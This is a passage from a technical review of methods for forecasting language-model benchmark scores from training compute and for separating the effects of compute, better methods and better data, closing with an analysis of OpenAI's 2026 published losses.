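where Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. On a logarithmic compute axis, Q traces an S. When Q is close to 1, −ln Q is nearly equal to the error rate, so at high scores the equation is an ordinary power law in error.

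The elasticity of Q with respect to compute is α × (−ln Q), which shrinks as the score rises. The gain in percentage points is largest in the middle of the scale. With an illustrative α of 0.2, ten times as much compute has these effects:

| Score before | Score after | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 4 |
| 10% | 23% | 13 |
| 40% | 56% | 16 |
| 70% | 80% | 10 |
| 95% | 97% | 2 |

Asking how many points ten times the compute will buy therefore makes little sense without the starting score.

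The Apple team trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the equation to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, all with 20 tokens per parameter, and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a science quiz, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. A broken power law with one bend had an average error of 2.5 points.

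The direct equation also beat the two-step method on the same runs, with an average error of 1.5 points. The two-step method's average error was 4.4 points when it used a straight line to convert loss to accuracy, and 4.7 when it used a sigmoid. Krajewski and colleagues say the two-step method does worse because the conversion magnifies any mistake in the predicted loss.

Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they merged their two steps into a single equation, errors rose on four of the eight benchmarks, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted curve no longer depended on model size. But they had only 16 finished runs with which to fit the merged equation's seven constants, whereas the Apple equation has two constants and was fitted to dozens of runs. The two-step method can also use unfinished runs to fit the sigmoid, which gave Bhagia and colleagues about 1,400 extra points. A direct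 fit is probably better for a developer with many finished runs, and the two-step method for one with few.

Bhagia and colleagues also extrapolated further, predicting models with about 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest ladder run, compared with 6.7 times for the Apple team. The Apple result therefore doesn't show which method is more accurate over a long extrapolation. The best-known long extrapolation is OpenAI's for GPT-4. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI fitted a power law to the average log pass rate on HumanEval problems, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The average followed a smooth trend, although scores on some individual problems got worse with scale.

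A second version of the Apple equation replaces A/C^α with separate terms for parameters and data, so it can handle models trained on unusually large amounts of text. Its average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points.

### Sudden jumps

Both methods assume that scores change smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described cases where they apparently don't. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted just by extrapolating from the smaller models. This worried both forecasters and people concerned with safety, since a dangerous ability might appear without warning.

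In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. In the earlier example of a ten-token answer scored by exact match, suppose the error per token halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Relative compute | Accuracy per token | Exact match | −ln of exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.01% | 9.2 |
| 10 | 70% | 2.8% | 3.6 |
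| 100 | 85% | 20% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 92.5% | 46% | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 96.3% | 68% | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 98.1% | 83% | 0.19 |

The largest gain in accuracy per token comes in the first step, when exact match barely moves. Exact match then rises from 3% to 46% over the next two steps, while accuracy per token rises by only 22.5 points, so the jump in exact match does not reflect a sudden change inside the model.

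A small test makes this worse. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the next would get about three right. A researcher would need roughly 10,000 questions to expect one correct answer from the smallest model.

Once the model is reasonably good, the numbers in the last column roughly halve at each step, which is the pattern in Krajewski and colleagues' equation. A power law in the error per token is therefore one possible reason their equation works. They don't offer their own explanation.

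*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports that smoother metrics remove some sudden jumps in benchmark scores but not all. Models trained from different random starting points can split into a group that has learned a task and a group that hasn't. The average score over many such runs may then rise gradually even though each run's score jumps.

Bhagia and colleagues normally compared the model's loss on the full text of each answer. When they instead listed the options in the question and asked for a letter, models scored no better than chance until they had several billion parameters. Accuracy then jumped during training at about the same step on every benchmark, around step 70,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model and step 20,000 for the 13-billion-parameter one. Since the benchmarks cover different subjects, the jump presumably came from learning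 to answer with a letter rather than from a sudden gain in knowledge. The small models' results could not be used to predict when this would happen, so the team needed checkpoints from the first half of the 7-billion-parameter model's own training run to predict its letter-format score on MMLU.

### Wrong answers and irregular benchmarks

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines where multiple-choice scores become hard to predict. The researchers used five families of open models and 12 benchmarks. For each question, they measured how well the result of each step in converting probabilities into a score correlated with training compute across the models in a family.

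On ARC Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. The next stage divides the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the available options, which reduced that share to about 40%. The final stage, which counts an answer as right only if it has the highest probability, reduced the correlations further.

The damage comes from the wrong options. In this invented example, a question has two options:

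| | Correct option | Wrong option | Share for the correct option | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.010 | 0.008 | 56% | Right |
| Larger model | 0.020 | 0.025 | 44% | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct option twice the probability that the smaller model does, as a scaling law might predict, but its answer is still marked wrong. Predicting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too. Smoother scoring doesn't solve this problem. The Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer, was about as hard to predict as the share in the fourth column.

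Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that includes the wrong answer options, but it made their forecasts worse, raising the average error from about 4 points to between 5 and 6. Given its actual value, this loss predicted accuracy better than task loss did, and they could predict that value about as accurately as they could predict task loss. But it varied so little between models that small errors in predicting it caused large errors in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, a difference of 0.04 nats separated random guessing from 83% accuracy.

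*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study that had tested models on 46 tasks. When plotted against loss on held-out text, scores closely followed a simple curve on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

Results on the same benchmark could also differ between studies or with the choice of held-out text. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in the number of answer options and in other ways. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to show no trend in a study whose models covered a narrow range of losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the held-out text from web text to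 computer code reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

That last problem arises when models with different training data are plotted on the same graph. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites research in which models with equal pretraining loss had matching capabilities despite differences in size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as their pretraining data was the same.

In contrast to these results, Krajewski and colleagues made only small errors, but they worked under much more favourable conditions. All the models in their main experiment used the same training recipe and data, which included code and mathematics. They chose 12 popular benchmarks, while the 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues reviewed include parts of BIG-Bench, where scores often jump. When fitting the equation, Krajewski and colleagues also dropped every run that scored less than 5 points above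 guessing, which removes the flat stretch before an ability appears. When they trained on web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, and only eight tasks rose more than 10 points above it.

Both results can therefore be right. A developer who keeps the training recipe fixed and whose models already score well above chance can forecast scores on popular benchmarks for modest increases in compute. Someone who picks a benchmark at random, or wants to know when models will first manage a task, can't rely on such forecasts. Krajewski and colleagues similarly note that extrapolation is reliable only above a level of compute that varies by task.

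### Pooling published models

Outsiders usually have to study models that other people trained. In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI examined how well training compute predicts benchmark scores across such models. When he extrapolated to ten times more compute, the average error was about 6 points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and about 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. Averaging reduces the error because overestimates on some tasks often offset underestimates on others.

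Ruan and colleagues use compute to predict a general capability score, then use that score to predict benchmark performance. Because they use the capability score instead of a loss, the method works even when nobody has published the model's loss. Several abilities that had seemed emergent followed a smooth sigmoid when plotted against the capability score. The forecaster still needs a separate line from compute to the capability score for each model family.

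Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, changed the question from what a typical model scores to what a developer could achieve. They collected results for about 5,000 published models and tested over 2,000 more, nearly all of them after post-training. For each benchmark they fitted a sigmoid in the logarithm of pretraining compute, placed so that 98% of models with a given amount of compute score below it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, less than twice Chinchilla's compute, the curves give:

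| Benchmark | Attainable score |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 56% |
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 54% |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 54% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% |

To test whether the curves hold over time, they fitted each one to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, up to March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, new models kept scoring above the old curve at the same compute, and the same happened to a lesser degree on IFEval.

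A flat limit that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. Knowing the compute helped, but less than one might expect. The check covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so it is evidence that the curves stay valid for a few months, not that they extend to larger models.

Post-training matters much more on some benchmarks than on others. Base models scored close to the limit for post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on MATH and IFEval. That limit rose consistently with compute, whereas base models with more compute quite often scored lower than ones with less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute is a better guide to a model's potential than to its score straight after pretraining.

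### Giving small models hints

Benchmark scores are hardest to forecast when every low-compute model scores close to zero. For example, Delphi's developers forecast their largest model's loss very accurately, but the Delphi models trained with less than 10²² FLOP solve only 0.5% to 2% of GSM8K problems, which leaves almost no trend to extrapolate.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the problems easier by controlled amounts. They either showed the model the first part of a worked solution, showed it the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence the choice of each token. The hint level H is zero on the original benchmark and rises as the model gets more help. They then fitted one sigmoid to compute and hints together, with extra constants for a minimum and a maximum score.

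An invented version without those extra constants shows how this works. Suppose the chance of solving a problem is

1/(1 + e^(−x)), with x = 1.5 log₁₀ C + 6H − 36

| Training compute (FLOP) | No hint (H = 0) | Half hint (H = 0.5) | Full hint (H = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.06% | 1% | 18% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.2% | 5% | 50% |
| 10²³ | 18% | 82% | 99% |

Both small models perform very poorly without hints. With a full hint they score 18% and 50%, and the difference shows how quickly accuracy rises with compute. The scores across hint levels show that a full hint raises accuracy as much as a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Together, these results imply that a model trained with 10²³ FLOP will score 18% without hints.

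On the real Delphi models, the team fitted the curve to runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOP and predicted the GSM8K score of the 10²³ FLOP model, 25.9%, to within 3 points. A sigmoid fitted to unhinted scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including runs of up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. Across Delphi and four families of post-trained models, on GSM8K and two much harder tests, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3. In the ordinary method's worst case, a sigmoid fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

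These are large gains on forecasts that direct fits can't make, but the team made the forecasts after the large models existed. They also left out combinations of models and benchmarks where every model scored zero or none did, so the 4.3 points apply only to cases chosen to suit the method. The Delphi result needed several training runs at most levels of compute. With one run at each level, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Someone also has to write a correct solution to every problem, which becomes more difficult as benchmarks get harder. Of the five model families, only Delphi's models share a single data recipe.

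### Measuring each question's difficulty

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, applied item response theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, to single questions instead of whole benchmarks. The formula is the same as the index's, except that each question has its own difficulty and slope, and a model's ability θ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

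θ = a ln C + b

The predicted benchmark score is the average chance of a right answer over all the questions. A benchmark's mix of difficulties therefore affects how fast its score rises with ability. For example, if three questions have slopes of 1 and difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, raising ability from 0 to 1 lifts the average score from 50% to 65%. If all three had a difficulty of 0, the same rise would lift it from 50% to 73%.

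Once other models' answers have established how difficult each question is, the method needs only a few questions to score a new model. The team used 6,612 checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 data mixtures. They estimated the difficulties from five of the mixtures, then tested models from the other 20 on 50 questions from each of ten benchmarks, or about 500 of the 37,682 available. They scored each answer by the probability the model gave to the correct option, which provides more information per question than marking answers right or wrong.

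The measure of forecast accuracy was how often results from small models correctly predicted which of two data mixtures would give the better 1-billion-parameter model. The method beat the alternatives on four benchmarks and matched the best alternative on MMLU and both ARC sets. It found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

Truong and colleagues attribute those failures to questions of nearly equal difficulty, which do little to distinguish between models. They also describe BoolQ and HellaSwag as extremely noisy. The first explanation is more convincing for HellaSwag, since Bhagia and colleagues found that loss varied less between checkpoints on HellaSwag than on any other benchmark they checked. The method also can't be used on a new benchmark until enough models have answered its questions.

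Ability estimated from ARC Easy alone predicted the scaling curve on ARC Challenge well. This approach could help predict scores on hard benchmarks if the easier test measures the same kind of ability.

### Training a network to forecast

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* forecasts scores with a small neural network instead of an equation. The network, NeuNeu, has 19.5 million parameters. It takes as input a model's benchmark scores so far, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities that the model currently gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It outputs a range of likely scores at a chosen later point in the run. NeuNeu was trained on data from 144 public training runs, each scored on 66 tasks.

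NeuNeu predicted accuracy for the rest of a new training run from the first 20%. Its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a sigmoid that maps loss to accuracy, even though the sigmoid was given the true future loss. NeuNeu also worked on models up to 12 times larger than any in its training data, on tasks absent from that data, and on a model that isn't a pure transformer. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the better score 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the sigmoid. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 78% of the time, so its uncertainty estimates are fairly reliable.

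About 90% of the improvement came from using a flexible network that takes the run's earlier scores as input, and only 10% from the token probabilities. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the sigmoid did not use those scores and applied the same curve to every model.

NeuNeu also has a narrower use than the other methods. It needs the start of the same run whose result it predicts, and it predicts at most a factor of five ahead in compute. That is useful for deciding whether to stop a disappointing run early, but a developer can't use it to predict the score of a run ten times larger without first training a fifth of that run.

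## Separating the effect of compute from better methods and data

Newer models are usually trained with more compute than older ones, and with better methods and data. A trend line fitted to published models' performance against training compute therefore measures the combined effect of all three. This is enough to forecast performance if spending and research continue as before, but not if chips run short or research speeds up.

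### Splitting the trend with a regression

The usual approach is to add the date to the equation. If y is a model's error or reducible loss, C is its training compute and t is the year of publication, then

ln y = a − γ ln C − δt

Here γ is the compute exponent and δ is the yearly improvement at fixed compute. If y stays constant while t increases, the compute needed for that performance falls at a rate of δ/γ a year. It therefore halves every

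H = (γ/δ) ln 2 years

This fall in required compute is what researchers usually mean by algorithmic progress, although it normally includes the effect of better data.

Suppose γ is 0.10, required compute halves every nine months, and developers use five times as much compute each year. Then δ is 0.092. An analyst who leaves out the date gets a slope of γ + δ/ln 5, or 0.157, and concludes that halving the error takes 82 times as much compute, when it takes 1,024 times as much with methods held fixed.

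Adding the date fixes this only if compute and date vary separately. If every model lay exactly on the fivefold trend, all the rows below would fit the data equally well, because y falls by 22% a year in each.

| Compute exponent γ | Yearly improvement δ | Required compute halves every |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.125 | 5 months |
| 0.10 | 0.092 | 9 months |
| 0.12 | 0.060 | 17 months |

Only models that used unusually much or little compute for their time help separate the effect of compute from that of better methods and data. If the correlation between the date and the logarithm of compute is 0.9, the standard errors of γ and δ are 2.3 times what they would be with no correlation. Overestimates of γ also tend to come with underestimates of δ. Since the halving time H depends on the ratio of the two, a modest error in the exponent can triple H.

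### Estimates for images and language

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, held performance fixed rather than using regression to separate the effects. They measured how much compute successive image classifiers needed to match the 2012 network AlexNet on ImageNet. By 2019, EfficientNet-B0 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months.

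The method is transparent, and because every network trained on the same images, none of the gain came from better data. But AlexNet's accuracy was a very low target by 2019, so an improvement that helps only large, accurate networks would hardly affect the result.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted published ImageNet results with an equation, based on scaling laws, that had terms for compute, data and better methods. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every nine months. They divided the credit for past progress using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors, and found that better methods mattered roughly as much as more compute.

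For language, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected over 200 results on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two standard test texts, from 2012 to 2023. In outline, their equation lets a model's effective parameters and effective data grow with the date:

L = E + A/(Ne^(pt))^α + B/(De^(qt))^β

After t years of progress in methods and data, a developer can reach the same loss with the number of parameters, N, smaller by a factor of e^(pt) and the number of training tokens, D, smaller by a factor of e^(qt), where p and q are the yearly rates of progress. Training compute is about 6ND, so the compute required falls at a rate of p + q a year. "Algorithmic progress in language models" estimated that it halved about every eight months.

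| Estimate | Period | Required compute halves every | 95% interval | Equivalent yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 2012–2019 | 16 months | — | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 4 to 25 months | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 8) |
| Ho and colleagues, language | 2012–2023 | 8 months | 5 to 14 months | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) |

The two image estimates are consistent even though they look far apart, because 16 months is well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval. That interval is wide enough to include rates of improvement in methods from slightly faster than chips to eightfold a year.

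Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold each year. Multiplying this by the language estimate gives a 14-fold yearly increase in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better methods. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for about 39% of that increase, and more compute accounts for the rest. Ho and colleagues also found that more compute had contributed more than better methods, even though the period they studied included the invention of the transformer.

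Separating the effect of compute from that of better methods and data matters for forecasts. On the corrected Chinchilla curve, increasing compute fivefold each year for three years lowers the forecast loss from 1.974 to 1.884. If better methods and data also halve the compute needed for a given loss every eight months, the forecast is 1.855.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

All these regressions assume that an innovation saves the same percentage of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Suppose instead that an old method and a new one have different exponents, γ₁ and γ₂. The number of times more compute the old method needs to match the new one is then proportional to

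C^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1)

A small increase in the scaling exponent can make compute savings grow substantially with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves a factor of 1.1 in compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If the old exponent were 0.050, a new exponent of 0.056 would be enough to produce that growth.

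Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of this effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate, based on the work of Ho and colleagues, that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Then they tested the main innovations of the period in small models, where the combined gain was less than a factor of 10. Other innovations from the literature added less than another factor of 10, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

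Larger experiments explained much of the rest. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at several scales, the transformers had a steeper curve, so their advantage grew with compute. By extrapolating this advantage to frontier scale and including the other innovations, they could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch to transformers. Many of the other innovations they tested barely changed the slope. Hestness and colleagues had found the same for architecture in general, but they compared no transformers.

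The extrapolation is long, so the figure of 6,930 is much less certain than it looks. The contrast with small models is harder to dismiss. Small models gained less than 100-fold over 11 years, so the compute they required halved no faster than about every 20 months, compared with about every nine months for a gain of 22,000-fold. A rate of algorithmic progress is therefore incomplete without the amount of compute it applies to.

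The division of credit between compute and better methods is partly arbitrary when a method's benefit depends on scale. If transformers help much more at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10¹⁹, some of the gain exists only because developers had both the transformer and the compute. A regression without an interaction between compute and date assigns that shared gain to compute or date depending on which models are in the sample.

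Some economists and forecasters model what would happen if AI took over AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. Many of their models depend on a ratio r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below. Davidson worries that past estimates of efficiency may include gains that would not appear with fixed compute, because they come from a time when compute was growing quickly.

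He illustrates the check with invented figures. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the 2026 methods appear to give a 3.3-fold gain. The company then trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching this model with the 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain.

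Measured in logarithms, the second gain is 24% smaller than the first. The same correction to r would lower an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. That seems right for a company's internal figures, but the argument doesn't apply to the historical regressions, which cover a decade of growth in compute.

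### Crossing recipes with datasets

"Better methods" in these estimates usually means everything except compute, including data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran experiments to separate the effect of the training recipe from that of the data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published recipe, starting with GPT-2's and ending with OLMo 2's, and one public text dataset. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

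They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because comparing loss would favour models whose training data resembled the test text. They repeated runs with different random seeds to reduce the noise.

Over six years, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score at 10¹⁹ FLOP by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. A statistical model that added a separate effect for each recipe and each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. The two gains were therefore mostly independent, so a new recipe didn't usually need new data to work, and vice versa.

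If the gains from data and recipes multiply, their combined factor is 44, and required compute halved about every 13 months. This is near the slow end of the interval from Ho and colleagues. Patel and Han emphasise that the factor for data is 3.24 times the factor for recipes. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, data accounts for about two thirds of the progress.

That share probably does not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han point out that much research on recipes has aimed to make large runs possible, by keeping training stable and within the available memory. Such work saves almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where little goes wrong. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less to a large model, which has the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering leaves less text, and a large model would have to be trained on it dozens of times.

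The choice of benchmarks may also exaggerate the gains from better data. Some of the newer collections use a classifier to select text likely to improve a model's performance. If that text resembles exam questions, the filtering will raise scores on OLMES more than it would on a broader test.

The share for data could also be larger at scale. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 5.8 billion, so even the oldest dataset was big enough. A run with a hundred times the compute would need 58 billion tokens, and a developer limited to OpenWebText would have to train on it more than six times over. The experiment therefore mostly measures improvements in the quality of data, while frontier developers also needed far more of it.

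### OpenAI's losses without compute figures

The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 are a harder case, because outsiders cannot run experiments and OpenAI has not said how much compute it used for each model. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked loss privately since at least 2019, and on its own held-out code since GPT-3.5. This section considers what explains the losses and leaves aside whether loss is the right measure of capability.

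Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses against release date, leaving out OpenAI's latest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Even the total improvement is hard to divide between compute and methods. GPT-4 (March 2023) had a loss of about 0.91, and a 2026 model had a loss of about 0.76. If the newer model used as much compute as GPT-6 Astra, which current estimates put at about 47 times GPT-4's, each of the following accounts fits both losses exactly. "Better methods" means that required compute halved every eight months for three and a half years.

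| What improved | Exponent | Floor | Forecast loss for ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 0.047 | None | 0.68 |
| Compute only | 0.178 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Compute and better methods | 0.024 | None | 0.72 |
| Compute and better methods | 0.178 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The first row is close to the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, so someone could argue that OpenAI has merely followed the old curve. The last row, which has the corrected Chinchilla exponent and an ordinary rate of algorithmic progress, implies that loss on this code can hardly fall further. In that case, no model could reach the losses between 0.68 and 0.70 at which Pachocki forecast new abilities. Two losses aren't enough to decide between these accounts, and thirteen wouldn't be enough either without compute figures.

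### Why the loss began to fall faster

More compute can't be the whole explanation if compute had already been growing steadily. Under a pure power law, a fall seven times as fast requires the logarithm of compute to grow about seven times as fast. If compute had been growing fivefold a year, it would have to grow about 90,000-fold a year instead.

But the compute behind OpenAI's base models may not have grown steadily. Assuming an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, the early trend implies that effective compute grew only 1.6-fold a year, far below the industry's rate. The later trend implies growth of about 45-fold a year, or 17-fold over the nine months from February to November. A developer could achieve a 17-fold increase once, for instance with six times as much compute and methods three times as efficient.

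Some evidence suggests that better methods explain much of the recent progress. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI thinks "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could come as soon as 2027, which implies that it believes one occurred in 2026. A METR employee, speaking personally in a comment reproduced by Don't Worry About the Vase, also thinks that gains in compute efficiency explain a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Anthropic's 2026 models are indirect evidence, since most of them, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each.

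A sudden, large increase in how fast methods improved in February would be harder to explain. AI systems now do a growing share of the research, which could speed it up, but the acceleration would probably be gradual.

**Catching up after a stall** explains the bend better. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed its problems and applied the accumulated research and spare computing power together. The timing fits. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra followed five to six months later, which is long enough for a large training run of three to four months.

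gw calls this the null hypothesis and does not claim to have proved it. Some of the evidence is a guess about which model is which on OpenAI's chart. Still, the longer trend supports it. From GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, loss fell from 0.99 by 23%. With an exponent of 0.05, that takes about a 200-fold increase in effective compute, or less than fourfold a year. Over the whole period there is no unusual speed to explain, though a curve with a floor would require more.

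Some of the fall in early 2026 also just returned loss to the level of 0.876 that GPT-4.5 had reached in February 2025. OpenAI's next main models after GPT-4.5 had gone back to a loss close to GPT-4's. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. Counting only the models that set a new record, loss fell by about 0.018 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by about 0.07 a year from GPT-4.5 to the model at 0.76. The fall still accelerated, but closer to fourfold than sevenfold.

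A measurement artefact could account for part of the remainder. Toby Ord suspects one, while Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it. An uncorrected switch to GPT-4o's tokenizer would have hidden some of the progress before 2026, about 0.045 nats if that tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens. The early trend totals only 0.066 nats over three years, so correcting for the switch could make it much steeper. The correction would not remove the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

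Heavier training on code, which Ord has also raised, could do more. Raschka expects some future gains to come from decisions such as how much code to put in the training mix. Ivanov found similar results on code and web text, which is evidence against the idea, but he studied how capability grows at a fixed loss, and only in open-weight models. His data would not show whether OpenAI changed its mix sharply in early 2026.

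Catching up, through better methods and more compute, seems the most likely main cause. If so, extending the 2026 trend would be a mistake, because a company can benefit from applying two years of accumulated research only once. The rate over the full four years is a safer guide.

### Comparing Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses alongside OpenAI's, and loss falls over time at both companies, so the improvement isn't peculiar to OpenAI's test code. The Rupture Brief points out that each company measures loss on its own codebase, which limits the comparison. Loss on more repetitive code has a lower floor and probably a different exponent, so neither the level nor the steepness of a company's curve shows whether it is ahead.

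Anthropic's data help explain why loss plotted by release date can go flat. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, as did OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Companies often build several products on one pretrained model, or on slightly updated versions of it. A year of releases may therefore include only one or two new large pretraining runs, and loss drops suddenly when the next one arrives. With so few independent runs, a line fitted to nine months of releases is weak evidence of a lasting rate of improvement.

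Release dates also differ from training dates. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the company paused training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026. Such a pause moves points on the graph to later dates without changing the loss reached with a given amount of compute.

### The data that would decide

The most useful missing figure is the pretraining compute of each base model, counted separately from reinforcement learning. With it, the four explanations would make different predictions:

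| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| More compute | Old and new models lie on one curve of loss against compute |
| Better methods | The 2026 models have lower losses than older recipes would reach with the same compute |
| Catching up | Little growth in pretraining compute or efficiency before 2026, then a jump in both, then slower progress |
| Measurement artefact | The acceleration shrinks when OpenAI reports bits per byte on several kinds of text |

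Compute figures alone would not show how much of the gain came from better methods, because some innovations work better at scale. To measure that, a company would have to train small models with its newest recipe and larger ones with an old recipe, then compare the two curves over the same range of compute. Davidson asks AI companies to publish this kind of comparison. Training with each recipe on each dataset, as Patel and Han did, would also show how much of the gain came from data.

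A company could separate the effect of compute from that of the recipe without repeating its largest run. Training a model with the 2026 recipe and GPT-4's compute would take about 2% of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra, and a series of smaller runs would show whether the new recipe's advantage grows with scale.
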